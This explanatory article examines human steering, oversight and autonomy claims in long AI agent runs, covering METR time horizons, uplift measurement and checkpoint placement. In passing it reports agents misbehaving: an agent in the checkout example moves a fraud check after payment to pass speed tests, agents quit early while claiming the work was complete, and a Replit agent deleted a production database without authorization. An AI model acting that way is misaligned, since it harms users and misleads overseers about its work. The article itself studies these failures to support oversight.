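# Human Steering and Autonomy in Long AI Agent Tasks

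## Long agent runs and the points where a person acts

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. Unlike a chatbot, which gives one answer and waits, an agent continues until it reaches the goal, hits a limit or stops to ask something. By late 2026 agents work like this for hours or days on software and research, and reports of what they achieve often omit how much a person contributed along the way. Steering is any human input that changes what an agent does or which of its results people keep.

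The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and tests, restarts the model after a crash and coordinates several agents at once. Many engineers call it a "scaffold" instead. An agent can also start and instruct another agent, called its subagent. A run is everything that the agent or group of agents does on one task, from the first prompt to the delivered result. A turn is the stretch of agent work between two human messages. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also uses human input as the boundary. Messages between agents don't end a turn, so a run with fifty subagents and one human prompt is a single turn.

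### One run, from first prompt to merged code

A developer might want customers to be able to click on an online shop's checkout page in under one second instead of three. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) uses nearly the same job as an example of a goal that an agent can pursue until it meets a stopping condition.

*Choosing the task* is a human act that comes before any agent runs. The developer's list also includes "make checkout nicer", but the developer doesn't assign it to the agent. Osmani explains that an agent working this independently needs a stopping condition that software can measure, and "nicer" doesn't provide one. The choice of task therefore affects the odds of success before the run begins. People make the same kind of choice on a much larger scale inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks,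 some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

*Writing the prompt* takes the developer ten minutes. The prompt gives the target, the test machine, and the rule that every existing test must still pass. The developer also includes a diagnosis, "I suspect the product images," which could save the agent hours of searching, or waste as many if it's wrong.

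*Building the harness* mostly happened weeks earlier, and a colleague did a lot of it. The harness has a script that measures loading time, a copy of the shop with invented customers, a spending cap, and a rule that restarts the agent if its process dies. None of this appears in the run as a human message, though without the measuring script the agent could not tell whether it was making progress.

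*Granting permissions* is the last step before the run starts. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action. Our developer loosens this rule by letting the agent edit files and run tests inside the copy of the shop without asking, but doesn't let it touch the live site.

The agent starts at nine in the morning. It measures the page, reads the code and starts two subagents, one to work on images and one on scripts, each in its own copy of the code. After forty minutes it stops and asks whether to drop support for old browsers, which would make the page faster. The developer *answers the question* with one word, "no", which rules out every solution that depends on dropping that support.

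By 2 p.m. the agent has tried the same failing fix six times. The developer stops it and restarts it from the version it had reached at noon, in effect judging everything after noon worthless, and then goes home. At 1 a.m., while nobody is awake, the process crashes and the harness restarts it. The agent finishes at 3 a.m.

The agent has left two working versions. One loads in 0.7 seconds but rewrites half the page, and the other loads in 0.9 seconds and changes forty lines. *Picking an output* falls to the developer, who takes the smaller change because the team will have to maintain it.

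While *checking* the work, the developer finds a problem. The tests pass and the measurement is real, but the agent saved a twentieth of a second by moving the fraud check to after the payment. No test covered the order of those steps. The developer sends the work back with a correction, and the agent repairs it in twenty minutes. The developer then merges the change into the shared code that the live shop runs on.

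The log of this run contains four human messages: the prompt, the answer, the restart and the correction. It leaves out the choice of task, most of the harness and the choice between the two versions, and the finished page shows almost none of the human involvement. Unger and Narayanan (2026) raise roughly this objection to agents in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They argue that developers evaluate agents on the final output and that the steps in between generally stay hidden, so people can't act on them. They add that delay also changes the relationship, because an exchange with a partner who leaves the room for twenty minutes after every question is delegation at best.

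### In the loop and on the loop

The developer in the example was a "human in the loop" for the merge, because the agent could not go past that point without a person's decision. During the day's edits the developer was a "human on the loop", meaning that the agent proceeded unless a person watching it intervened. Most sensible runs probably combine the two and require a person's decision before anything that is hard to undo.

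Both labels describe an arrangement, and either arrangement can be in place without a person really overseeing the agent. Osmani names approval fatigue as the typical failure when an agent asks before every consequential step, because the requests start to feel alike and the person clicks yes. A human on the loop has to be watching, and nobody was watching between six in the evening and three in the morning. Some products also hand approvals to a second agent. Osmani's example is a review feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which passes boundary decisions to a separate reviewer agent. That may well be a good safeguard, but it does not put a human in the loop.

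### Why running time does not measure autonomy

The longest turn in the checkout run lasted thirteen hours, from the restart at two in the afternoon until three in the morning, largely because the developer went home. If the developer had stayed late and typed "keep going" at eight, the same work would have counted as two turns of six and seven hours.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats turn duration as an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and subagents working in parallel also shorten the turn, while users who attempt harder jobs lengthen it. Turn duration also misses steering that happens before the turn begins. If a person writes a twenty-page plan and then leaves the agent alone for ten hours, the turn is very long even though the run was heavily steered. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product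 jointly produce the autonomy anyone observes, so turn duration can't be attributed to the model alone.

This number is often confused with another one measured in hours, the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes for leading models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. For example, according to Understanding AI, one of METR's tasks is to write custom graphics-chip code for trade executions while preserving all functionality, which takes human programmers about eight hours.

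METR gets from such tasks to a horizon in three steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task. Then it fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human time. With *t* for the human time, the curve has the form

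P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. Solving it for 80% gives t = h × 4^(−1/β), so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% one. A horizon without its success rate is therefore half a number. Nor does 50% mean a coin toss on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest.

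METR says its time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Anthropic compares a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with turns of which only one in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes, and because of this difference in speed, the two figures do not conflict.

METR's newest figures are in its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Wijk and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019.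 Faisal gives no success rate with the work-week figure, so we can't assume that a model will finish any given task of that length.

The figure also rests on strong assumptions. METR has described its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with results that software can score, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human in the comparison resembles a new hire or contractor who has never seen the project, and someone who knows the code would often be quicker. Faisal notes that most human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

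The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks solid, but the exact number of hours doesn't. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the older tasks, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

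In METR's tests, agents work without human help during the task, but staff are involved in other ways. They choose the task and the harness, adjust the harness on a small practice set, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, and review runs in which the agent may have gained its score by a trick. They don't answer the agent's questions or tell it where to look.

Agents do less well on work inside companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The investor and author Ramez Naam makes the harshest comparison, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may come from inferring those horizons from a general benchmark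 index, and some of the tasks that employees hand over may be impossible for anyone, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Another plausible cause is that METR's tasks include everything the agent needs to know, while an employee's request depends on months of shared context that somebody has to supply as the work goes on.

Models also showed weak judgment in METR's own tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before.

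### Three reasons to ask how much steering there was

The developer of the checkout page wants good work. For that purpose, a human input is worthwhile if it improves the result, and it hardly matters who gets the credit.

The shop's owner may care more about whether somebody could have stopped the agent and whether it could have reached the live site or the customers' data. Anthropic argues that this kind of oversight requires a person to be able to intervene when it matters, but not to approve every action.

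A third person may want to know what the model can do, or who deserves credit for the result. Usually that person is assessing a claim that an agent produced something with little or no human steering (an autonomy claim). Testing it means working out what the agent would have produced without the human input and where the decisive ideas came from.

These questions can have different answers for the same run. Barring the agent from the live site was decisive for control, but it didn't make the page faster and doesn't reduce the agent's credit. The sentence about the product images gave the developer no control. But if the images did turn out to be the problem, that sentence helped the work a good deal, and it would be false to say that the agent found the cause by itself.

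The answers differ even more when a person picks among several attempts. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of five, and a person launches ten independent attempts and keeps one that works. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, which is the relevant figure for someone who needs the problem solved and can recognise a solution. The agent's success rate in a single attempt is still 20%, and a reader who wants to know that rate can't work it out from a report that shows only the winning attempt.

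## Kinds of human input and how to measure what each adds

A person can affect a run in six ways. Before the agent starts, a person can choose the problem and specify it, which means stating what would count as done. While the agent works, a person can push it, which means keeping it working without telling it how to solve the task, or direct it by supplying content, such as an idea, a plan or a correction. Once there are results, a person can select which problems, attempts or outputs count, and check whether the work is right.

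The examples below come from two invented jobs. A company wants to move its billing program to a new programming language, and a group of agronomists wants to know why its harvest model fails in dry years.

| Kind of input | Coding example | Research example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | "Move the billing program, not the reporting tool." | "Find out why the model fails in dry years." |
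| Specifying it | "Every 2025 invoice must match to the cent." | "Halve the error on these five farms." |
| Pushing | "Keep going, some tests still fail." | Restarting a crashed search with another day of computing time |
| Directing | "The rounding error comes from the tax table." | "Add soil depth to the model." |
| Selection | Merging the third of five finished versions | Publishing the one model in forty that beat the old one |
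| Checking | Recalculating twenty invoices by hand | Testing the model on a farm the agent never saw |

Messages often belong to more than one kind. In the checkout run, "I suspect the product images" appeared among the specifications in the prompt, but it was directing, because it gave the agent a place to look. The restart from the noon version was both pushing and selection. Checking differs from the other kinds because a check that finds nothing wrong leaves the work unchanged. Such a check isn't steering, but it does affect how much anyone should trust the result. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research in information theory, advises authors to describe the solution and its verification separately instead of giving the whole paper one label.

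In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) entered agents in a public contest to predict how human cells respond when researchers turn down single genes. They sorted all 302 messages that the researcher in charge had typed and classed 178 as steering. The steering messages had a median length of ten words. Of these, 49 were research directions or corrections (directing), 32 were decisions about what to submit (selection) and 21 were go-aheads, which are close to pushing. Another 34 were status checks.

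The largest class, with 42 messages, was changes to the harness. The table has no row for these because a harness can contain any of the kinds of input already listed: a scoring script is specification, an automatic restart is pushing, and a file of tips is directing. It makes more sense to classify each part of a harness than to treat the harness as a seventh kind.

### Counting bits

How often a person intervened is a poor guide to how much the interventions added. One way to measure their contribution is by the information they supplied. If N options are equally plausible before a person speaks and M remain afterwards, the person has supplied log2(N/M) bits, where each bit halves the options. For example, if a bug could be in any of 64 files and a colleague narrows it to four, the colleague has supplied log2(64/4) = 4 bits.

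Picking one of 16 attempts also supplies at most 4 bits, and fewer if several attempts would work. If four work and the person picks any of them, the choice only narrows 16 attempts to 4, which is 2 bits.

Options are rarely equally plausible, so the calculation has to account for how likely the agent thought each one was. An answer it expected with probability p supplies log2(1/p) bits. The developer's "no" about old browsers supplied one bit if the agent thought both answers equally likely, but only 0.15 bits if it was already 90% sure the answer was no. The number of bits therefore depends on whose expectations are used, and anyone who reports it should say whose they were.

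*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a tighter limit for selection. It bounds how far the probability distribution of the best of n attempts can differ from that of a single ordinary attempt. The bound is log n − (n−1)/n with natural logarithms, which is about 2.6 bits for 16 attempts. The rest of the 4 bits needed to pick one of 16 only identifies the winner's position in the list, which was arbitrary.

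The number of bits in an input also limits how much it can help. *The Advice Complexity of Online AdWords with Hard Budgets* (2026) studies programs that must make each decision before seeing what comes next, but receive advice from a source that knows the whole problem. Advice of b bits can only select one of 2^b versions of the program. A program that guessed its advice at random would pick the right version once in 2^b tries, so good advice can multiply the chance of success by at most 2^b. Likewise, a person choosing among 16 attempts can raise the success rate at most sixteenfold. If the agent solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, even a perfect judge can raise its success rate to at most 1.6%.

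The ceiling is much less restrictive when the agent is already fairly good. One bit can double a success rate of 45%.

### Uplift and the neutral replacement

The second measure is uplift, the success rate with a given human input minus the success rate with its neutral replacement. A neutral replacement is either a scripted message with no content or a random choice. For the hint about the tax table, it might be "Please continue with the task as described", sent at the same moment. For picking one of five versions, it is a random pick from the same five, and for choosing a problem, it is a random draw from the same list of candidates.

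Comparing a human's message with an irrelevant one of the same length isolates the effect of its content better than comparing it with silence, because any message can change what a model does. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) repeated a simulated financial agent's instructions at every step in one arm and legal boilerplate of the same length in another. The probability that the agent showed its intended persona was 66.5% with no repetition, 62.7% with the boilerplate and 87.3% with the instructions. Repeating the instructions therefore raised the probability by about 21 percentage points compared with no repetition and about 25 compared with the boilerplate.

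Comparing an input with no input can also overstate what the input adds. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) examines messages that one language model sends to another, and the gain from picking the best answer with hindsight. Changes with no relevant content, such as reordering the answer options, reproduced a median of 76% of that gain once the researchers matched how often the answers changed. Most of the apparent benefit came from having a second, different answer to choose from.

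The closest published model for such a test is in Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*. They take a failed run, restore the environment to its exact state before one step, put in a better action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they restore the same state, replay the agent's own original action and let it continue five more times. The score is

(successes after the new action)/5 − (successes after the original action)/5

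The second term removes the runs that would have recovered anyway, along with any effect of the restart itself. The corrections here came from other models, but the calculation would be the same for corrections from people. Corrections from the best of 13 models raised success by 51.3 points on 62 failed runs. Canale and Soulis had picked failures from which the agents recovered on their own only 3.5% of the time, so the result shows what a good correction can add when the agent badly needs one, and ordinary runs leave less room for improvement.

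Inputs can also make results worse. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) inserted automatic advice at every step but the last of 1,864 recorded runs and followed about 82,000 continuations to the end. On one benchmark, advice at a random step of a run that had originally succeeded lowered the score by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of the original runs instead of replays without advice. A run with a perfect score can only stay level or get worse when replayed from the middle, even without advice.

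### When bits and uplift disagree

Suppose the billing agent reports that it has finished while 30 of 400 tests still fail. A human who replies "keep going" supplies at most one bit of information, because the agent can only stop or continue. But if the agent was about to stop, that reply may determine whether the program ever works.

Agents often stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of 665 runs on research-engineering tasks ended because the agent quit, at a median of 32% of its time budget. In 87% of these cases, the agent's last message claimed the work was complete. Runs by the same model on the same task that had about the same score when the other agent quit, but kept working, gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. Those agents continued unprompted, so the figure shows that there was more to gain but doesn't measure the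 effect of a message prompting an agent to continue.

Replacing "keep going" with a neutral message in a test takes some care, because "keep going" has almost no content itself. "Noted" is a reasonable replacement, since it also gives the agent another turn but doesn't ask for more work. A second test has a timer send "keep going". If the timer does as well as the person, the benefit came from the pushing and not from the person's judgment about when to push.

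A short remark can also be decisive because of what it points out. In the virtual cell contest, the researcher noticed that one of the six metrics in the official score had been zero in every entry. Identifying one metric out of six takes about 2.6 bits of information. The agents then made the error behind that metric a separate goal, and the official score rose by 0.0448, the largest step of the month and about a third of the total gain. Later the researcher suggested a specific published method, which passed the team's own tests but lowered the official score by 0.0054. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpreting results helped more than proposing methods. They may be right, but nobody reran the month without the remark, and the agents might have noticed the zero themselves a day later.

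The opposite case is a detailed plan that the agent didn't need. If a plan for the billing program settles ten design questions with four sensible answers each, it picks one of 4^10 possible plans, which is 20 bits. But if the agent would have found the same plan, or another that works equally well, the uplift is zero. (Measured against the agent's own expectations, a plan it was bound to choose supplies hardly any bits either. The 20 bits are what it tells a reader who had no idea which plan to expect.)

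Something similar seems to happen with context files, the documents in which developers describe their project and its conventions for coding agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested files averaging 641 words on 138 real tasks. The files made runs more expensive and raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found that Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without a file and 25 of 45 with one, while Codex succeeded in 30 of 51 without and 29 of 51 with. Khatri read the near-misses and found that the agents had mostly failed for lack of engineering skill, not for lack of a fact that the file could have supplied. Both studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and both compared the file with no file, not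 with neutral text.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions in the files well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose measuring this as steerability, the similarity between what an agent does after an intervention and what the person wanted it to do. An agent can score perfectly on steerability while the uplift is zero, if what the person wanted makes no difference to the result.

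Success rates can also miss a benefit. One of Khatri's files included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. On that project, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished in about a quarter less time. Five tasks are weak evidence at best, but a developer who pays by the hour might care more about the time saved than about the success rate.

### Twelve successes against seven

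Say a person gives an agent the same hint in 20 runs and 12 succeed, while 7 of 20 runs with a neutral message succeed. The uplift is 60% − 35% = 25 points. Its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/20 + 0.35 × 0.65/20) ≈ 0.153

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +55 points. Forty runs, which could easily take a month of computing time, are compatible with a hint that does slight harm and with one that rescues most of the failures. With these success rates, it would take about 60 runs of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of telling the uplift from zero.

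Runs of a single task also provide little information about other tasks. Khatri's simulations suggest that reliably detecting a 10-point uplift takes 120 to 200 different tasks, and that repeating the same few tasks barely helps.

An anecdote is like one of those 40 runs without any others to compare it to. If the hint's true effect were exactly 25 points and it never caused a run to fail, 7 of the 12 successes with the hint would have happened without it. Someone who reports one of those 12 ("I gave it the hint and it worked") is therefore more likely than not describing a run that would have succeeded anyway.

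A single success shows that the agent can succeed with that input, and earlier failures without the input can make the success much stronger evidence that the input helped. If the agent had already failed in 30 independent attempts with a neutral message instead of a hint, its unaided success rate is probably below 10%, and a success right after the hint is hard to attribute to luck. Keeping a record of the failed runs therefore provides much better evidence than remembering only the success.

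When a comparison is impossible, the next best method is to read the logs carefully. *PILOT in the Loop* (2026) describes agents that another model supervises and corrects as they work. The researchers read the logs of successful runs and excluded corrections that were redundant, came too late or were ignored by the agent. They judged that the corrections had helped in only 2.3% of successes with one model and 10.6% with another. This is weaker evidence than a rerun, because whoever reads the log has to imagine what would have happened without the corrections.

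*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) explains that sending the recorded messages to a new run afterwards isn't enough to get the comparison, because the new agent takes a different path and the old messages no longer fit it. For example, "Use the second option" means nothing to an agent that never offered any options. Anyone who wants to measure uplift should plan for it before the run, or at least save the state of the environment before each intervention.

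### Scores for the human share

Other researchers have tried to put a number on the human contribution directly. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned bits into a proportion. Let x be what the person typed and y the text that the model produced. The human contribution is

φ = I(x;y) / I(y)

Here I(y) = −log p(y) measures how surprising the text would be if the model produced it without a prompt. The numerator, I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x), is how much the prompt reduces that surprise. If the model would produce a paragraph with probability 2^−100 unprompted and 2^−20 after the prompt, the prompt accounts for 80 of the 100 bits and φ is 0.8. In real conversations that Xie and colleagues scored, φ was 93% for an editing request and 16% for a creative-writing request.

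Human annotators agreed with the score's ranking in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts. This is weaker support for the score than it seems, because Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and told the annotators to judge contribution as the share of information that came from the human, which is what the formula computes.

The measure also has a version for cases where nobody knows the prompt. It assumes that a plausible prompt would have given the tokens (words or word fragments) an average probability of at least τ. For a text of N tokens, the smallest human share that fits this assumption is (I(y) + N log τ)/I(y). This lower bound sometimes falls below zero.

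The score is an awkward measure of credit because it can vary even when the person does exactly the same thing. If the prompt is the same title each time, the score is lower when the text is longer or the model is on a more random setting. Xie and colleagues apply the score to written text such as news articles and poems, and leave code to later research. They warn that selecting and editing may add creative value that the score leaves out, and that information isn't the same as creativity.

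This problem is worse for agent runs because the score doesn't measure whether the result works. Suppose an agent would have continued only one time in ten without a message. Telling it "Keep going" then makes the final program at most ten times as likely, which adds at most 3.3 bits. A substantial program contains thousands of bits, so φ would be well under 1%, even though the agent would have failed to finish the program nine times out of ten without the message.

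*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) looks at goals instead of wording. Its system breaks a conversation into separate requirements, and a language model judges who introduced each one and what earlier step prompted it. In 638 chat logs, the AI models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping and 96–99% of the execution.

Kim and colleagues also track indirect influence. For example, a person may read a model's draft, notice something missing, and ask for it. They would not have made that request without the draft. This makes it harder to decide how much credit the person deserves for directing the work, because a clever correction may have come from a line in the agent's own report.

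People are also unreliable judges of their own contribution. When ten participants saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. The system is limited too, because it infers influence only from reading the conversations. Nobody removed a message to test whether the requirement would have appeared anyway.

### If every run starts with a person

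An obvious objection to any claim of autonomy is that somebody trained the model, built the harness and chose the problem, so no run is free of human input and "autonomous" means nothing.

The facts behind the objection are right. In the cases that *From Formulation to Articulation* surveys, people formulated or selected the research question that mattered. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted mathematics and machine learning, sorts such work by level of autonomy, and even the highest level includes regular human review and changes of course. The harness also matters. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18% of 50 finance tasks in one harness and 84% of them in another.

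Autonomy is always relative to a named set of inputs, so the word can have a definite meaning even when people supplied some of them. Calling an agent autonomous means that certain inputs were absent, with the others taken as given. Similarly, a student who sits an exam alone has no help during it, though other people wrote the questions and the textbook. "The agent moved the billing program autonomously" is too vague to be wrong because it leaves out which inputs were absent. A testable version is "Given the old program, 400 tests and this harness, the agent moved the billing program with no human message after the first prompt", which a single later human message in the log would refute.

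This also means a run can be autonomous in one respect but not another. The checkout agent worked without any human message from the restart until three in the morning, but the run as a whole still included directing because the prompt contained a diagnosis.

A relative claim, such as that an agent worked autonomously "given a plan", can be true but worthless if the plan contained the whole solution. The inputs that a claim takes as given therefore need as much scrutiny as the ones it excludes. The natural test is to measure their uplift, in this case by replacing the plan with a one-line description of the task and seeing how often the agent still succeeds.

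The contribution of training is harder to measure because nobody can rerun an agent without it. Training is the same in every run of a given model, so it cancels out in a comparison of runs with and without a hint, unless the training data contained the answer. In that case, the agent may have worked without any human message and still not have discovered anything.

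## Deciding what to delegate and where to put checkpoints

Few jobs suit an agent from beginning to end, so it makes sense to divide the job into parts before the first prompt and ask four questions about each part: how easily somebody can check the result, whether anyone can undo a mistake, whether the written goal is complete, and who is responsible for the outcome. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, grades tasks on nearly the same four scales. For the billing program, the answers might look like this.

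| Part of the job | Cheap to check? | Possible to undo? | Goal complete? | Who answers? | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the invoice calculations | Yes, against the 2025 invoices | Yes, in a copy | Yes | Lead developer | Agent works alone until the invoices match |
| Rewriting the payment reminders | Only by reading them | Until they go out | No, nobody has settled the tone | Head of customer service | Agent drafts, person chooses |
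| Deleting the old database | Yes | No | Yes | Operations manager | Person approves just before |
| Keeping or dropping an old rounding rule that overcharges some customers by a cent | No | Partly | No | Finance director | Agent lists the effects, person decides |

Checking is cheap only when there is something outside the agent's own work to compare the result with. Li and colleagues recall a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Nobody could have found the error by rereading the report, only by looking up the judgment. They also prove a general version of this. If two runs leave identical records but only one of them has kept to its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. A second monitor reading the same record doesn't help. The old invoices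 are valuable because the agent didn't write them. (Turning them into tests is itself a way of steering.)

When an action can't be undone, the timing of the check matters more than its quality. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, without authorization to change anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that once deployment makes an action irreversible, a later checkpoint can only document the result. The agent also has to stop while it waits for approval, or it may do the damage before anyone can refuse.

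A goal can be incomplete for two reasons. The person may know what they want but have forgotten to write it down, in which case the agent can ask. Or nobody may have decided yet, as with the rounding rule. Someone with the authority to decide then has to do so, because an agent that picks an option is making company policy, even if it picks the more sensible one.

It matters who answers for an agent's work when something goes wrong. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Li and colleagues add that whoever signs off needs the evidence, the time and the power to stop the system. A finance director asked to approve 4,000 lines of code at five on a Friday may have the power, but lacks the evidence and the time.

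*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements once performance data show that the agent is reliable. For a first run with a new agent or harness, that means starting with more checks than seem necessary.

### When to ask and when to guess

Even in a well-divided job, the agent will reach choices that nobody foresaw, and it can either guess or stop and ask. Suppose that asking costs c, a wrong guess costs L, and the guess is right with probability p. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average, while asking always costs c. Guessing is cheaper when (1 − p)L < c, or

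p > 1 − c/L

If a question takes three minutes of the developer's time and a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, the agent should act without asking only when p, its probability of guessing right, is above 1 − 3/60 = 0.95. An agent that is 90% sure whether the shop still supports old browsers should ask, because guessing would waste six minutes on average and asking takes three.

This is a special case of a rule that Horvitz developed in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or acted. Horvitz assigned each option one utility if the user wanted the service and another if they didn't. The threshold for switching between two options is the probability at which their expected utilities are equal. LookOut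 had one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting. If a right action has utility 0, a wrong action −L and a question −c, the higher threshold is 1 − c/L.

The threshold depends on how much time a question takes and how much time a wrong guess loses. If the question interrupts the developer's other work and takes 15 minutes in all, the threshold drops to 0.75. If the question takes three minutes but a wrong guess would destroy data that takes 10,000 minutes to rebuild, the threshold rises to 0.9997. Hardly anyone could show that an agent is that reliable, so it's simpler to require approval for that action every time. Bundling five questions into one five-minute message reduces the time to a minute each, which raises the threshold to about 0.98, so the agent should ask about more things but interrupt less often.

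The rule assumes the person's answer is always right. If the person is right only with probability h, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − h)L, and the condition becomes p > h − c/L. With h = 0.98, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.95 to 0.93.

Estimating p is harder. An agent's stated confidence is weak evidence, because agents in the research-engineering runs often reported finished work when they had quit early. A count of right and wrong past guesses is better. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, make a similar estimate of how often an agent gets a step right, and suggest starting from benchmark results and updating them with each success or failure. If the benchmark results count as nine right guesses and one wrong one, and the developer then sees 28 right and 2 wrong, the estimate is 37/40, or 0.925. If asking takes three minutes and a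 wrong guess wastes 60, this agent should keep asking.

### Thirteen steps at 95 percent

Small error rates compound over a long run. If each step is right 95% of the time when all earlier steps were right, the chance that 13 steps are all right is 0.95^13, or about 51%, and a fourteenth step brings it below half. At 99% per step, the chance falls below half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

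Li and colleagues use this relation to calculate how far apart checkpoints can be. They choose a target τ for the probability that everything since the last checkpoint is right, and solve p^n ≥ τ for the largest whole number of steps:

n = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13 steps. Raising the target τ to 0.9 reduces that to 2, while raising p to 0.99 with τ still at 0.5 increases it to 68.

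The formula needs a fixed definition of a step. For a coding agent, a step could be one cycle of editing, testing and retrying, in which case p already accounts for any repairs made within the cycle. Each stretch between checkpoints must start from a correct state, and p must be a lower bound that holds at every step, including the hard ones. The steps needn't be independent, because p is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps were. Li and colleagues say that p can be validated only in each deployment, so a benchmark figure is at best a first guess.

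Real agents can do better or worse than the simple model predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derived the same relation earlier by assuming constant accuracy and no self-correction, then found that models violate both assumptions. Li and colleagues report that, in its experiments, earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first, while one model that did reason stayed fairly stable up to its hundredth turn.

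Agents also repair many mistakes. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), researchers read the successful runs on 36 tasks and found that the agent had made, diagnosed and fixed an error in 39–44% of those runs. Under a model of task success that assumes no recovery from errors, all of these runs would be failures.

An agent's ability to recover from a mistake depends heavily on whether the mistake produces a visible error. An agent that chose the wrong spreadsheet at step 8, for example, sees nothing unusual at step 9. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled when no error message prompted them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) gave agents control of computer workflows of 60 or more steps in which they had already gone wrong, without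 telling them. GPT-5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%, though newer models may do better.

Checkpoints can be much further apart when an agent repairs more of its own errors. If an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs half of its errors before the next step, its effective p is 0.975, and the interval between checkpoints grows from 13 steps to 27. If it repairs only a fifth, p is 0.96 and the interval is 16 steps.

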